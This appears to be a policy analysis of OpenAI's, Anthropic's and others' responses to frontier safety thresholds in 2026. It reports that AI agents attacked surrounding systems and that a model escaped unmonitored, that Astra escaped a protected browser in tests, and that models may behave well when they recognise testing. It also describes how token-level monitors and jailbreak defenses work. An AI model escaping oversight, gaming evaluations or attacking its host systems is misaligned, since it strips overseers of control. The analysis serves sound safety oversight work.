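| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July incident, until each task had a safer setup | Hugging Face incident |
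| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August, until the work met them | Possible Critical capability |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Probably both |

OpenAI's earlier models were rated High in cybersecurity, and the company's framework lets training continue at that level. The two-week pause, the broadest halt to training, was therefore a response to an accident.

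### Was this the halt in OpenAI's framework?

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described the August steps as consistent with the framework's rules. OpenAI acted before it had proof and held back its largest run until new requirements were in place. It reported that the slowdown caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

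But OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It continued training and tests that met the new controls, as well as smaller reinforcement learning runs. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger security requirements, so some of this work continued while it was still implementing them. The framework's wording suggests that development should stop until the safeguards exist.

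The formal rating also came four days after the large run had restarted. If only a formal rating triggers the halt, OpenAI had nothing left to halt by then, because it had already chosen its safeguards. If "cannot rule out" is enough, as OpenAI's own practice implies, the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered more than it did. The halt is best described as partial, because it covered the riskiest work but not everything the framework seems to require.

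OpenAI deserves credit for the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

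The Critical threshold refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI described expert tests on only two. A company that wanted to stay at High could have argued that two systems are not "many".

### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, to 8.5 percent. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also needs its other safeguards, which include classifiers and a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers risky.

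OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task, as the agents had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra's true rate could still be above zero. If there were 100 tests, for example, seeing no attempts would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3 percent. A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

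Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference, which means running a model to produce output, is only part of training. If it took up 60 percent of a run's computing power, monitoring would add about 12 percent to the total.

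The July incident showed why OpenAI was willing to accept this drawback. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that bases safeguards on estimated capability can fail the same way.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work.

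### Who outside OpenAI checked

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra. When it announced the Critical rating on 1 September, it mentioned external red teaming but named no outside body that had confirmed the rating or agreed that the safeguards were sufficient.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The federal review process for new models was also voluntary, and its details were not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public evidence that OpenAI paused, and that it was right to resume, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

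Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three-week hold on the largest run after 7 August was long enough by that measure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

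OpenAI has still not published its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, so the unclear halt clause that applied to Astra may also apply to the next model that reaches the Critical level.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic took a different position on 14 August, between OpenAI's two announcements. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new Risk Report, Axios reported. Anthropic's next test concerned the speed of its own research.

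From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

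METR published its results on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
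| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic may have gone through a slow period before late 2025, which would also exaggerate the increase.

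Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the results as a single jump followed by the old pace. That explanation no longer works well when the unreleased models are included. So checking a threshold about the speed of AI research requires access to internal data that the public does not have.

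METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a serious one for a company worried about a race, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead.

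### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

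Anthropic's definition also requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect now without significant help from AI, and METR's figures may fall short of that. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 / 1.2). With the same 80 percent share, the current pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to count as a doubling. This calculation is rough and uses uncertain numbers, but it shows how people could accept METR's estimate and still disagree about the threshold.

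Cotra also explains why even doubling the pace of progress would be a dramatic change. Progress depends partly on computing power, so research methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so labor would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

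In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considers those polls very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. The figure agrees with Cotra's, but that may be a coincidence.

### The August report and the November declaration

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

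Anthropic's statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because a reader could take "less than 2" to mean 1.3 and would not guess that the company was so close to its own threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

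In May, METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, finding that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The events of November appear to support the second criticism.

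Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

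One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast lets a company respond earlier. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is already finished, which is a weakness of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR could not publish. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

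Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public therefore learned from a document written for investors that Anthropic had met perhaps its most important threshold.

### What the declaration required of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out plans for this threshold, including the "eyes on everything" system, the "moonshot" security research, and systematic alignment assessments using interpretability and adversarial testing. Anthropic should then report its progress and findings in its Risk Reports. Most of these plans were under way before November. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

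It is unclear whether the declaration triggered an external review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on future models, and it had just said that Mythos 5.2 was probably not over the threshold. It could therefore have met the threshold as a company without any existing model requiring a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request one. Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027, should show how the company interprets the rule.

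METR did its work before the declaration, when the policy's two conditions did not require a review. The work was also more thorough than some earlier checks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

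There is no public sign that Anthropic slowed down. Its policy requires a delay at this threshold only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, and the company has not said that either condition holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace its development alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, the threshold marks the start of something Anthropic is trying to achieve, so a voluntary delay is unlikely.

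### Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable pause or declared that a model had reached one of its most serious thresholds. This is weak evidence that no model has reached one, because Google has not committed to disclosing such a case.

No similar case seems to be public in China either, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have no published thresholds. The closest event is Zhipu's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights in August, which shows that a Chinese company may hold back a release for safety reasons without an if-then commitment. However, there was no published standard for deciding when the model had become safe enough.

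### How a 45° rule would have judged the two cases

Sam Altman's explanation for OpenAI's slowdown was close to the AI-45° law. According to Axios, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The two-week pause fits that principle better than it fits OpenAI's framework. The July incident had shown that OpenAI's safeguards were too weak for the models it already had, which was a reason to slow down whether or not any model had crossed a new threshold.

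By September, a 45° rule would have been harder to apply. Astra's refusal rate and its behavior around security systems had improved greatly, so someone using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach to SafeWork-R1 could have plotted Astra as a success. It is harder to pass on the expected-damage scale, where a nearly fivefold cut in successful jailbreaks offsets only a nearly fivefold increase in the damage each one can do. If a model breaks into well-protected systems by itself, the damage could easily increase by more than that, although restricted access and monitoring would reduce the danger. OpenAI's if-then rule at least gave the company a clear reason to act on 7 August, before anyone had estimated these quantities.

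The 45° diagonal would have been a stricter rule for Anthropic than its own policy. Suppose capability and safety had each been improving by 10 points a year, and the rule allows a gap of 10 points. If capability speeds up to 20 points a year and safety does not, a developer that began on the diagonal reaches that limit in one year. Anthropic would then have to double the rate of safety improvement or slow capability development. Its own policy lets it continue without showing that it has done either.

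AI might speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would let safeguards grow along with capability. But METR's evidence of faster progress is strongest for tasks whose results are easy to grade, and much alignment research is hard to grade. METR has estimated how fast Anthropic's capabilities are improving, but there seems to be no public estimate of how fast its safety is improving.
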